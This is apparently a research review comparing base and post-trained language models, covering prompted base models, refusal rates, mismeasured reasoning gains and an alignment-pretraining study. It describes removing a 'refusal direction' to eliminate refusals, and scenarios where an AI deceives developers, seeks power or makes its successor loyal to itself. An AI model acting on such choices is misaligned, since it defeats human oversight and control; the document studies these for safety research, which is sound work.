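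Hua and colleagues report that Mistral-7B with their prompt beats its instruct version on all three of their benchmarks. The instruct version is again v0.1, so the result doesn't show that prompting matches later post-training. Their scores also can't be compared with those from 2023. Mistral-7B with URIAL scored 4.63 under the original judges and 4.50 under GPT-4o, on nearly the same questions. The 0.13 difference is two-thirds of the lead that Lin and colleagues reported for URIAL over the instruct model.

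### Refusals without safety training

Models can refuse harmful requests without post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a chat-style layout without examples. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Chat training therefore added 42 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmful requests.

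Labelling the speakers may be enough to elicit some refusals, because assistants in ordinary text sometimes turn down improper requests. A commenter on the post notes that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The discussion also includes a test of Pythia-12B, an older open model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers, and 100% when the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. In many of those refusals, the model claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help, so they aren't equivalent to a chat model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues warn that the exact rates mean little, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's behaviour a lot.

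The researchers also looked inside the models for a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B almost eliminated their refusals, whether it had been calculated from the base or the chat model. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Removing the direction failed in LLaMA 1 7B, so chat training may have built a new mechanism in that model.

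### The superficial alignment hypothesis

All these results bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 supervised examples and got good answers from it.

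URIAL supports the hypothesis for single, ordinary questions, since a prompt of 1,011 tokens can't contain the knowledge needed to answer them. The gap on MT-Bench is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because adding two-turn examples closed some of it and a better prompt might close more. The comparison can therefore show that a capability was present before post-training, but not that it was absent.

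The hypothesis is also vague about what counts as knowledge or format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

A program here can be a prompt, a small training set or a set of changes to the weights, together with the code to apply it. According to the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once one has a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. The team compresses prompts and training examples with the model, so text the model predicts well adds little length.

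One of the programs, only 4,358 bits long (about 545 bytes), brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, a school maths test. Without help, none of the three base models tested had exceeded 29.6%. URIAL and other prompts were among the best of the very short programs, but their gains were modest. Higher scores required small training sets or changes to the weights, and a program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%.

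The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score the team could reach rose from 58.4% to 82.8% with post-training. If the base model had lacked only the right format, it should have come closer to the post-trained score, although a better program might exist. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K training data, which could explain part of these differences.

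This definition answers a common criticism, raised by Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, that performance often keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a high score may require a long program even when a short program is enough for a fairly good score. However, they deliberately set no threshold for "short" or "good", so their results describe a trade-off between program length and performance and can't settle whether alignment as a whole is superficial.

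Evidence from inside the models is mixed as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped the internal states for a text between base and post-trained versions of a model. Swaps from the middle of the network onward didn't change the model's judgement, which suggests that post-training had left the representation of the text largely intact. But in some models, including Olmo 3 Think, less information was available after post-training at the position where the model gives its answer. The hypothesis may therefore hold for how a model represents a text but not for how it uses that representation.

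### How bare are current base models?

Pretraining text has always contained some instruction data, although comparing a prompted base model with a chat model assumes that such data arrives only in post-training. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) points out that models may learn how responses relate to instructions from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining text. Many developers now also add instruction data to pretraining data on purpose.

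Olmo 3 is a well-documented example of a base model trained on instruction data. To prepare it for post-training, Ettinger and colleagues drew 1.1% of its 100-billion-token midtraining mix from SFT data for Tulu 3, an earlier instruct model, and 5% from Flan, a collection of tasks with written instructions. The Tulu data alone has about a million times as many tokens as URIAL's prompt. The mix also contains reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and questions and answers generated by other instruct models. OLMo 2's developers had already drawn their midtraining data from a collection that included 17 billion tokens of Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

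In small-scale trials, Ettinger and colleagues added a new set of reasoning examples, most of them generated by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to a mixture of maths and code. Base scores rose by about 14 points on competition maths and by 14 and 20 points on two programming tests. These gains came before post-training began, so they count towards the finished base model's score when it is compared with its instruct version.

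Suppose a base model with a good prompt scores 40% after pretraining and 60% after midtraining on instruction data, and its instruct version scores 70%. Post-training appears to add 10 points over the midtrained model but 30 over the pretrained one. Training on instruction data may account for most of the 30 points whichever reference is used. A developer who moves SFT data from post-training to midtraining can make post-training look less important without changing the finished model.

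The discussion of Kissane and colleagues' post raises the same problem for refusals. Commenters noted that Alibaba's report on Qwen2 mentions instruction data and synthetic text from Qwen 1.5 models in pretraining, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. The Qwen 1.5 base model handled its chat template without difficulty, while Gemma 2's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given Google's chat template. Qwen 1.5's ease with the template suggests that it was also trained on chat data, but Alibaba hasn't said so.

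Transcripts of ChatGPT conversations on the web are another possible source of base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because its web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked transcripts can't be the only cause. But its refusals were short and blunt, while those of the two newer models often resembled a chat model's. Leaked transcripts would explain this difference, but so would LLaMA 1's weaker general ability, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

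Using an earlier checkpoint avoids part of the problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the last checkpoint of Olmo 3's first training stage for most of their experiments, before the developers deliberately added instruction data in midtraining. That checkpoint is a better reference for the total effect of instruction data, while the midtrained one is right for the effect of post-training alone. Both were still exposed to any chatbot text in the web data the developers collected. When a developer releases only the finished base model, outsiders can measure how well it responds to a prompt, but not how much of that ability came from instruction data.

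## Reasoning gains over wrongly measured base models

A base model can also look weak because researchers tested it badly. The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. They concern capability rather than alignment, but maths answers are either right or wrong, so a faulty reference score is easier to detect.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the model attempts each problem several times. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In 2025, some papers reported large gains from surprisingly little information. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) trained models on a single problem. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues) assigned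 the rewards at random.

### How much of the gain remains

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind, including these two. They compared the starting models' reported scores with official scores from Qwen's developers or scores from a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was so low that the size of the improvement was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

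The standardised scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu co-wrote both that paper and the criticism, so the criticism is not fully independent of the scores it relies on. The table applies the correction to results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a base model from Alibaba with extra maths in its training data.

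| Training | Reported before | Reported after | Standardised before | Reported gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| One problem, 7B model | 51.0 | 79.2 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| Random rewards, 7B model | about 49 | about 70 | 64.3 | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct rewards, 7B model | about 49 | about 78 | 64.3 | 28.8 | about 14 |

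The last column combines two test set-ups, because the scores after training come from the criticised papers. If a better set-up would raise those scores too, the remaining gains are underestimates. It is safer to retest both models in the same way, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the base model scored 64.3 and the trained models scored between 76.5 and 79.4, so a gain of 12 to 15 points remains. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the base model's release, the base model scored 8.7 and the trained models between 7.8 and 10.7, which is within the noise. The official instruct model scored 82.9 on MATH-500, higher than all three trained models.

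Random rewards produce about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards when gains are measured from the reported starting score, but less than half when they are measured from the standardised score. The two trained models differ by 7.4 points in either case, because the starting score cancels out. A model trained with random rewards is therefore a useful matched control for measuring what the information in the rewards adds.

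### How a base score comes out too low

One cause of mismeasurement is the chat template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official template greatly lowered the base models' scores on MATH-500. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was adaptation to the template, since training brought the model to roughly the score it already had without one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also warns that prompt format can substantially shift these models' starting scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruct models, by contrast, did worse without the template.

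Base models can also score too low because the grading program can't find their answers. Graders often look for the final answer inside a formatting command that draws a box around it. Wang and colleagues report that their smaller base model used this command in only about 60% of its responses on MATH-500, and that training raised this to nearly 100%. They then trained the model with a reward for any answer the program could read, whether right or wrong. Its score rose from 36.0 to 65.0, 77% of the gain from rewarding correct answers on the same 1,209 problems.

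Most of the base model's unboxed responses didn't reach the right answer. A second language model, told to look for correct answers with or without a box, scored the base model at 35.8%, almost the same as the program's 36.0%, so a more forgiving parser would not have helped. Learning the format therefore seems to have included learning to finish a solution.

A prompt can teach some of this too. Wang and colleagues compared training on their single problem with putting the same problem in the prompt as a solved example:

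| MATH-500 score | No examples | Four official examples | The single example in the prompt | Trained on the single example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 36.0 | 49.8 | 59.0 | 72.8 |
| 7B model | 51.0 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 79.2 |

For the larger model, the gain falls from 28.2 points over the bare base model to 3.8 over the best prompted one. This comparison avoids the first table's weakness because all the scores come from one set-up. The smaller model still gains 13.8 points over its best prompt, which agrees with Askell and colleagues' finding that prompts work better on larger models.

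The choice of examples greatly affected scores. The four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code improved MATH-500 scores but lowered the larger model's score on the AMC 2023 competition from 35.3 to 20.9. The single example instead raised it from 35.3 to 48.4. That example concerns wind pressure on a sail, and its recorded answer is slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. The base model could already do nearly all of the problem, so it seems unlikely that it learned much new mathematics from the example.

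Wang and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to format. Training on the single example with correct rewards beat training on it with the format reward by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and by 5.8 on average over six tests. Their evidence supports some improvement beyond format, but less than the rise from 36.0 to 73.6 suggests.

Sampling settings also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 1, scores moved by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model. A limit on response length can cut off a solution before it reaches the answer, so it is marked wrong. The papers they surveyed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, so comparing the published scores directly could easily favor models tested with longer limits.

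Small test sets add noise to these comparisons. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds. The same model's score also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models this way, they found no significant improvement over the starting model.

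Even a standardised score can be too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3 on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the general version of the small model. Wang and colleagues measured 3.2 and raised it to 43.6 by training the model on a single problem, the sail problem. One problem could hardly have taught the model enough maths to gain 40 points, so both starting scores probably reflect the test format more than the model's ability.

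### Why random rewards can help

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested random rewards on a toy problem with two actions that are equally good on average. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so their effects should average out, and with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, they did. GRPO, which most of these papers use, came to favour whichever action the base model was already more likely to choose.

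Clipping, a part of GRPO, could produce this bias. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion in one update, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping only restrains decreases. Wu and colleagues argue that, because of this asymmetry, random rewards make likely tokens even more likely. If a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, those answers are among its likely tokens.

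Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to have memorised much of MATH-500. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, Qwen's rate was 0%. On new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, correct rewards brought steady improvement but random rewards did not.

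Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noise in such rewards, treats the question as open. Besides memorisation, the possible explanations it lists are a tendency to solve problems in the style of computer code, which clipping would amplify, and the strength of the model. One study supports the last explanation, as it found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping bias too small to matter. The studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

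Every version of the explanation depends on the starting model. In *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study surprising claims about training on one example, with inaccurate rewards or only on wrong answers, and ask when they hold. They link the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task. Results from training on a single problem fit this account, with gains of 28 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only about 6 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1 for the instruct version of the small Qwen maths model.

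*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training a model with coin-toss rewards to measure how much performance further training can bring out without feedback on correctness. This would be a stronger reference than a prompt for testing claims that rewards for correct answers taught a model something new. However, it requires a training run, and if random rewards fail to bring out an ability, that doesn't prove the model lacked it.

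### One attempt or many

All the scores so far are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the test score is the average over all its problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves nine of them with probability 0.2 each and never solves the tenth. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other four.

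| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 4 | 53% | 60% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% |
| 16 | 87% | 60% |

Training has tripled pass@1 while reducing the number of problems the model can ever solve. Users would therefore prefer the trained model if they get only one answer and the base model if they can easily check many.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that real models follow this pattern. Trained models led at small k, but base models overtook them when k reached the hundreds. Base models also solved nearly all the problems that their trained versions solved. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, only 0–1% of problems were solved by the trained model but not by its base model. They conclude that current methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already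 produce.

Zhang and colleagues found the same convergence in Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one attempt, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 64 attempts, the scores were 51.9% and 43.3%, and with 256 they were 61.4% and 61.6%.

At high values of k, pass@k can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses nearly always include the right one. Pass@k is therefore better evidence of ability when someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

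Some results point the other way, especially on tasks that pretraining covers poorly. Wu and colleagues created arithmetic problems that combine five or ten familiar operations at random, so these combinations can't have appeared in the training data. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. This suggests that reinforcement learning can help a model combine familiar steps more reliably than resampling would, at least if the model is good at those steps. The result doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models took hundreds of attempts to catch up, far more than 16.

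*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss with 5 or 10 attempts, but in the other studies the base models overtook the trained ones only with far more attempts than that.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k doesn't distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) therefore divides a change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right once finished), and reach (solving problems the other model can't).

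Leaving reach aside, the score is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose the starting model finishes 60% and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% right, for a score of 76.5%. In Yang's split, the parts are:

- Finishing: (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.85 = 25.5 points
- Reliability: 0.60 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 3 points

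Changing the order of the calculation would give 24 and 4.5 points, because some attempts are right only thanks to both changes.

Yang defines reach as the trained model's score on problems the starting model left unsolved, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model left unsolved. A problem counts as unsolved when a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. A model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves, so without the subtraction, the starting model's bad luck would count as new ability in the trained model.

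The study tests 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on physics and maths. The starting points are "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The reinforcement-learning literature calls them bases, but they have already been post-trained. The results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model, a case Yue and colleagues had left open.

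With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score, whether it rose or fell. Yang then picked the problems on which the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens. On these, the starting models scored 44% with 4,000 tokens but 80% with 64,000, above the 68% that the trained models had reached with 4,000. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from writing less, which is still valuable to a user who pays by the token.

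The result was different in the 16 of 20 cases where the starting model had enough room, meaning it already finished at least 93% of its attempts at the limit used in training. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while the share of attempts finished rose by only 0.2 points. A strict grader explains some of the gain in reliability. In 12 of 40 sampled problems where the trained model was right more often, the only difference was in the form of the answer or in the grading.

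Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five held up as real differences in physics. On 121 of the 144, the starting model got 56 more attempts per problem and solved 87.

The finding that the gains are rarely reach depends partly on how an unsolved problem is defined. A problem doesn't count as unsolved if the starting model never gets it right but leaves one attempt unfinished. Such problems account for about a tenth of the gain when the starting model has enough tokens, and about a third when it doesn't. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems of this kind that the trained models had solved. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model with unusually long training. Language models did most of the close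 reading of solutions, and one author checked a sample.

A tight token limit can also make a trained model look worse. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B learned to write longer answers, and the share it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Yang recommends reporting the share of finished answers with every score, and comparing models using a token limit at least as high as the one used in training.

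### Borrowing four tokens in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues look for where in the responses the gain arises. At every position, they run Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version on the text generated so far. If the two models agree on the most likely next token, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they disagree, the trained model's most likely token is added instead.

The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 18.44%, which recovered 90.5% of the gap to the trained model's 19.32%. On MATH-500, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gap for three pairs of models.

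Replacing a small share of tokens can change behaviour a lot, because an early replacement affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens, the combined responses 6,217 and the trained model's 6,504. The same caution applies to the token analysis behind URIAL.

The first replacement was always the word "Alright", which begins the trained model's answers. Starting the base model's response with that word and making no further replacements raised pass@1 to 13.23%, closing 35% of the gap. When the baseline is the base model with this one-word prompt instead of the bare model, the gain from reinforcement learning is 6.1 points instead of 9.3, and the share recovered by borrowing tokens falls slightly, to 86%.

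The later replacements contributed another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not reproduce their effect. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement gave a score of 14.74%, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choice of token. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set places lowered the score to 4.48%. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

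With 256 attempts, the combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. The trained model's choices can therefore help on hard problems even when its own pass@256 is no better than the base model's. But the method runs both models together and needs the trained one to choose the tokens, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have found those solutions alone.

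### What carries over to alignment scores

The precautions about measurement apply almost unchanged to alignment studies, which should report how many of the base model's replies were complete and how many the judge could score. As a close equivalent of the format-only reward, researchers can train a control on responses with the same layout and tone but without the values under test. The test for memorisation also works on alignment benchmarks, since their questions are on the web too.

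Testing a base model badly may bias safety results in the opposite direction from maths results. An unfinished maths solution counts as wrong, so bad testing lowers the base model's score and exaggerates the gain. When a base model responds to a harmful request by going off topic, the response usually counts as safe, as with Olmo 3, so bad testing can hide part of the benefit of alignment training.

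*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that such training can turn abstentions into confident answers. Some of those answers will be right, which raises accuracy, but an honesty test should penalise the wrong ones. The same change in behaviour could therefore count as progress on an accuracy test and as harm on an honesty test.

Pass@k needs the most care when applied to safety. One correct solution in 256 attempts is useful if a program can pick it out, but a model isn't safe because one of its 256 replies is harmless. For safety, the relevant measure is often the probability of at least one harmful reply. A model that complies with a harmful request 1% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts.

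The distinction between reliability and reach also matters differently for reasoning and alignment. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, claims that it teaches new reasoning are too strong. In alignment, greater reliability is often the goal. Almost any base model can sometimes produce an honest answer or a refusal, but training it to do so consistently is still useful.

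## Alignment pretraining before and after post-training

Researchers who start from an existing base model can't control what it learned in pretraining, so Tice and colleagues trained their own base models and varied the pretraining text about AI. They suspected that models learn from such text how AI systems behave. A model trained on many accounts of scheming machines might then scheme when its prompt calls it an AI. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Every model went through the same post-training, so the study also shows how much of an effect in the base models remains in the finished assistants.

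### The models and the questions

The four main models each have 6.9 billion parameters:

- The unfiltered model, which is the control, trained on ordinary web text with its usual share of writing about AI.
- The filtered model trained on the same kind of text, minus the documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI.
- The misalignment model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI takes a misaligned action.
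- The alignment model trained on ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario, one aligned action and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from an AI safety textbook.

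For each article question, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. They generated none for the textbook questions, which are the held-out set. The held-out scenarios are new, but they have the same author and two-option layout as the article questions, so results on them can't show whether the documents change behaviour outside such questions.

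Each question appeared in eight formats, half of them with the options in reverse order. For base models, all eight formats began with a statement that the model is an AI and included an instruction to answer with a single letter. The base models were therefore prompted models, although the prompts contained no example answers. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned answer 50% of the time, as would a model that always chose the first option.

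A strong model can easily recognise the misaligned options. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

### From 45% to 9%

Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Base model | Article questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
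| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misalignment documents | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Alignment documents | 9.2% | 5.9% |

The alignment model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered one. Tice and colleagues describe these differences as a "36% improvement" and a 22% improvement, but both figures are percentage points. The relative falls are 80% and 71%. A reader who took "36%" as a relative change would expect the alignment model to give 29% misaligned answers, close to the filtered model's 31%. On the held-out questions, the fall from 40% to 6% is 34 points, or 85% in relative terms.

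The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model may barely distinguish the two options, in which case training on the alignment documents taught it both to tell them apart and to prefer the better one. It also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, which pulls a score towards 50%. But a modest bias would have little effect. If the model had chosen by position alone on a fifth of the questions, its rate on the others would be 43%.

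The misalignment documents raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and by less than 1 point on the held-out ones. The paper's error bars of one or two points reflect differences between the eight formats but not between training runs, because the team had the resources for only one run per model. The 6-point rise is therefore weak evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment.

Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed much more than stories about dangerous machines. The keyword list flagged any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". One removed document reports a public discussion of military ethics at a university. The fall from 45% to 31% is therefore the effect of removing most text about AI, good and bad.

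The team also combined filtering with alignment documents, which lowered the rate on article questions to 4.2%. Filtering therefore reduces the rate by 14 points on its own and by 5 points when the model also gets alignment documents. The second reduction is larger in relative terms (54% against 31%), though the team calls it marginal.

### The same models after post-training

All the models then went through SFT and DPO, following the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning. The team tested them with instructions for answering and nothing else, and with three system prompts. These called the model an AI assistant, a helpful AI assistant, or a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant (HHH). The rates of misaligned answers to the article questions were:

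| Model | Base | Instructions only | "AI assistant" | "Helpful" | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| Alignment documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 9.3% |

With the HHH prompt, the rounded rates are 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the alignment model, a reduction of 25 points, or 74% in relative terms. The unrounded rates give 24 points and 72%. With instructions only, the reduction is 22 points, or 62%. The benefit is largest in points with the "AI assistant" prompt, at 29, and largest in relative terms with the HHH prompt.

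Calling the unfiltered model an AI assistant raised its rate by 6 points on the article questions and by almost 10 on the held-out ones. The same words raised the filtered model's rate by about 1 point on each set. This fits the idea that text about AI shapes what a model does when its prompt calls it an AI. Each comparison uses one set of weights, so differences between training runs can't explain the rise within a model. But the same words lowered the rate of Llama 2 7B, which the team also tested, from 44% to 30%.

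The base models' prompt already identifies them as an AI, so the "AI assistant" column is the closest match for measuring the effect of post-training. By that measure, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than 4 points. The HHH column would give a drop of 11 points, but most of that comes from the change of prompt. The paper's base-model table has no HHH column, so it doesn't show what effect that prompt would have without post-training.

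The alignment documents have the largest effect on these scores, whether they are counted first or last. Starting from the unfiltered base model, post-training lowers the score by 3.7 points, the HHH prompt by another 7.5, and the documents by another 24.2. If the documents are counted first, they lower it by 35.5 points, post-training then raises it by 3.2, and the HHH prompt lowers it by 3.1.

That ranking depends on the model, though. For Llama 2 7B, replacing the bare instructions with the HHH prompt lowered the rate from 44% to 19%. This 25-point reduction is as large as the one the alignment documents produced in the team's own post-trained models. For the unfiltered model, the same change of prompt lowered the rate by 1.4 points. A model that responds better to its system prompt may benefit less from special pretraining data.

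### Why these scores can't rank pretraining against post-training

The alignment model gave slightly more misaligned answers after post-training than before, with an increase of 3 points with the matching prompt and 4 with instructions only. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two sets of training data. The synthetic documents concern loss of control, such as an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power. The safety data in post-training comes mostly from datasets about misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous instructions. Post-training of this kind does little to reinforce the aligned action in the test scenarios, and it changes the weights in other ways.

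The alignment model scored 9% without any post-training, and the unfiltered model scored 34% with it. This gap doesn't show that pretraining works far better, because of the same mismatch: the team wrote the pretraining documents around the test questions, while the post-training data addressed different risks. Tice and colleagues warn that this complicates direct comparisons between the two methods. A fair comparison would need post-training data on deception and power-seeking, and perhaps a second test about misuse.

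Another limit is that the matched control was weak for its size, and a better-trained model would have less room to improve. With the HHH prompt, the official instruct model OLMo 2 7B gave misaligned answers to 7.7% of the article questions and 3.7% of the held-out ones, compared with 9.3% and 7.1% for the alignment model, even though OLMo 2 was trained without the team's synthetic documents. This comparison does not replace the one with the matched control.

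### Adding the documents late

The team also trained models that got the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra stage of a billion tokens after midtraining. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of the amount in the main models. The rates on the article questions were:

| Documents | When added | Base | Instructions only | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
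| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Alignment | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Alignment | After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | After midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In base models, later documents had larger effects. The rates of 67% and 74% are well above chance, which makes them much better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the 51% in the main experiment. The pattern was the same on held-out questions (60% and 68%).

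Post-training then changed the models' ranking. Adding the alignment documents after midtraining gave the best base model, with fewer than 1% misaligned answers, but post-training raised its rate to 15% with instructions only. The model that got the documents throughout pretraining ended slightly lower, at 13%. Using base scores to decide when to add the documents would therefore have led to a different choice than using post-trained scores.

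The midtraining version also matches the control most closely, because the two models share a pretraining run. The main alignment model needed a separate run with the data in a different order. In the midtraining version, alignment documents lowered the post-trained rate by 11 points with instructions only and by 20 with the HHH prompt, compared with 22 and 24 in the main model. The gap could come from the main model's earlier start, the tenfold difference in synthetic text, or chance. The versions with an extra stage have a weaker control, because the unfiltered model was not trained on an extra billion tokens of ordinary text.

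The main misalignment model had a higher misalignment rate than the control before post-training, but a lower one afterwards, by 8 to 16 points depending on the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The two late versions don't show this reversal. The main model's rate had also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents stayed the same, and the team found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain the drop.

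### Further fine-tuning and other tests

Developers often fine-tune an assistant again for a particular job. In the February 2026 version of Tice and colleagues' paper, the models generally kept the rates they had after post-training when they were fine-tuned further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. This result doesn't support the claim in the December 2025 draft that harmless fine-tuning pushed the models back towards their rates from before post-training.

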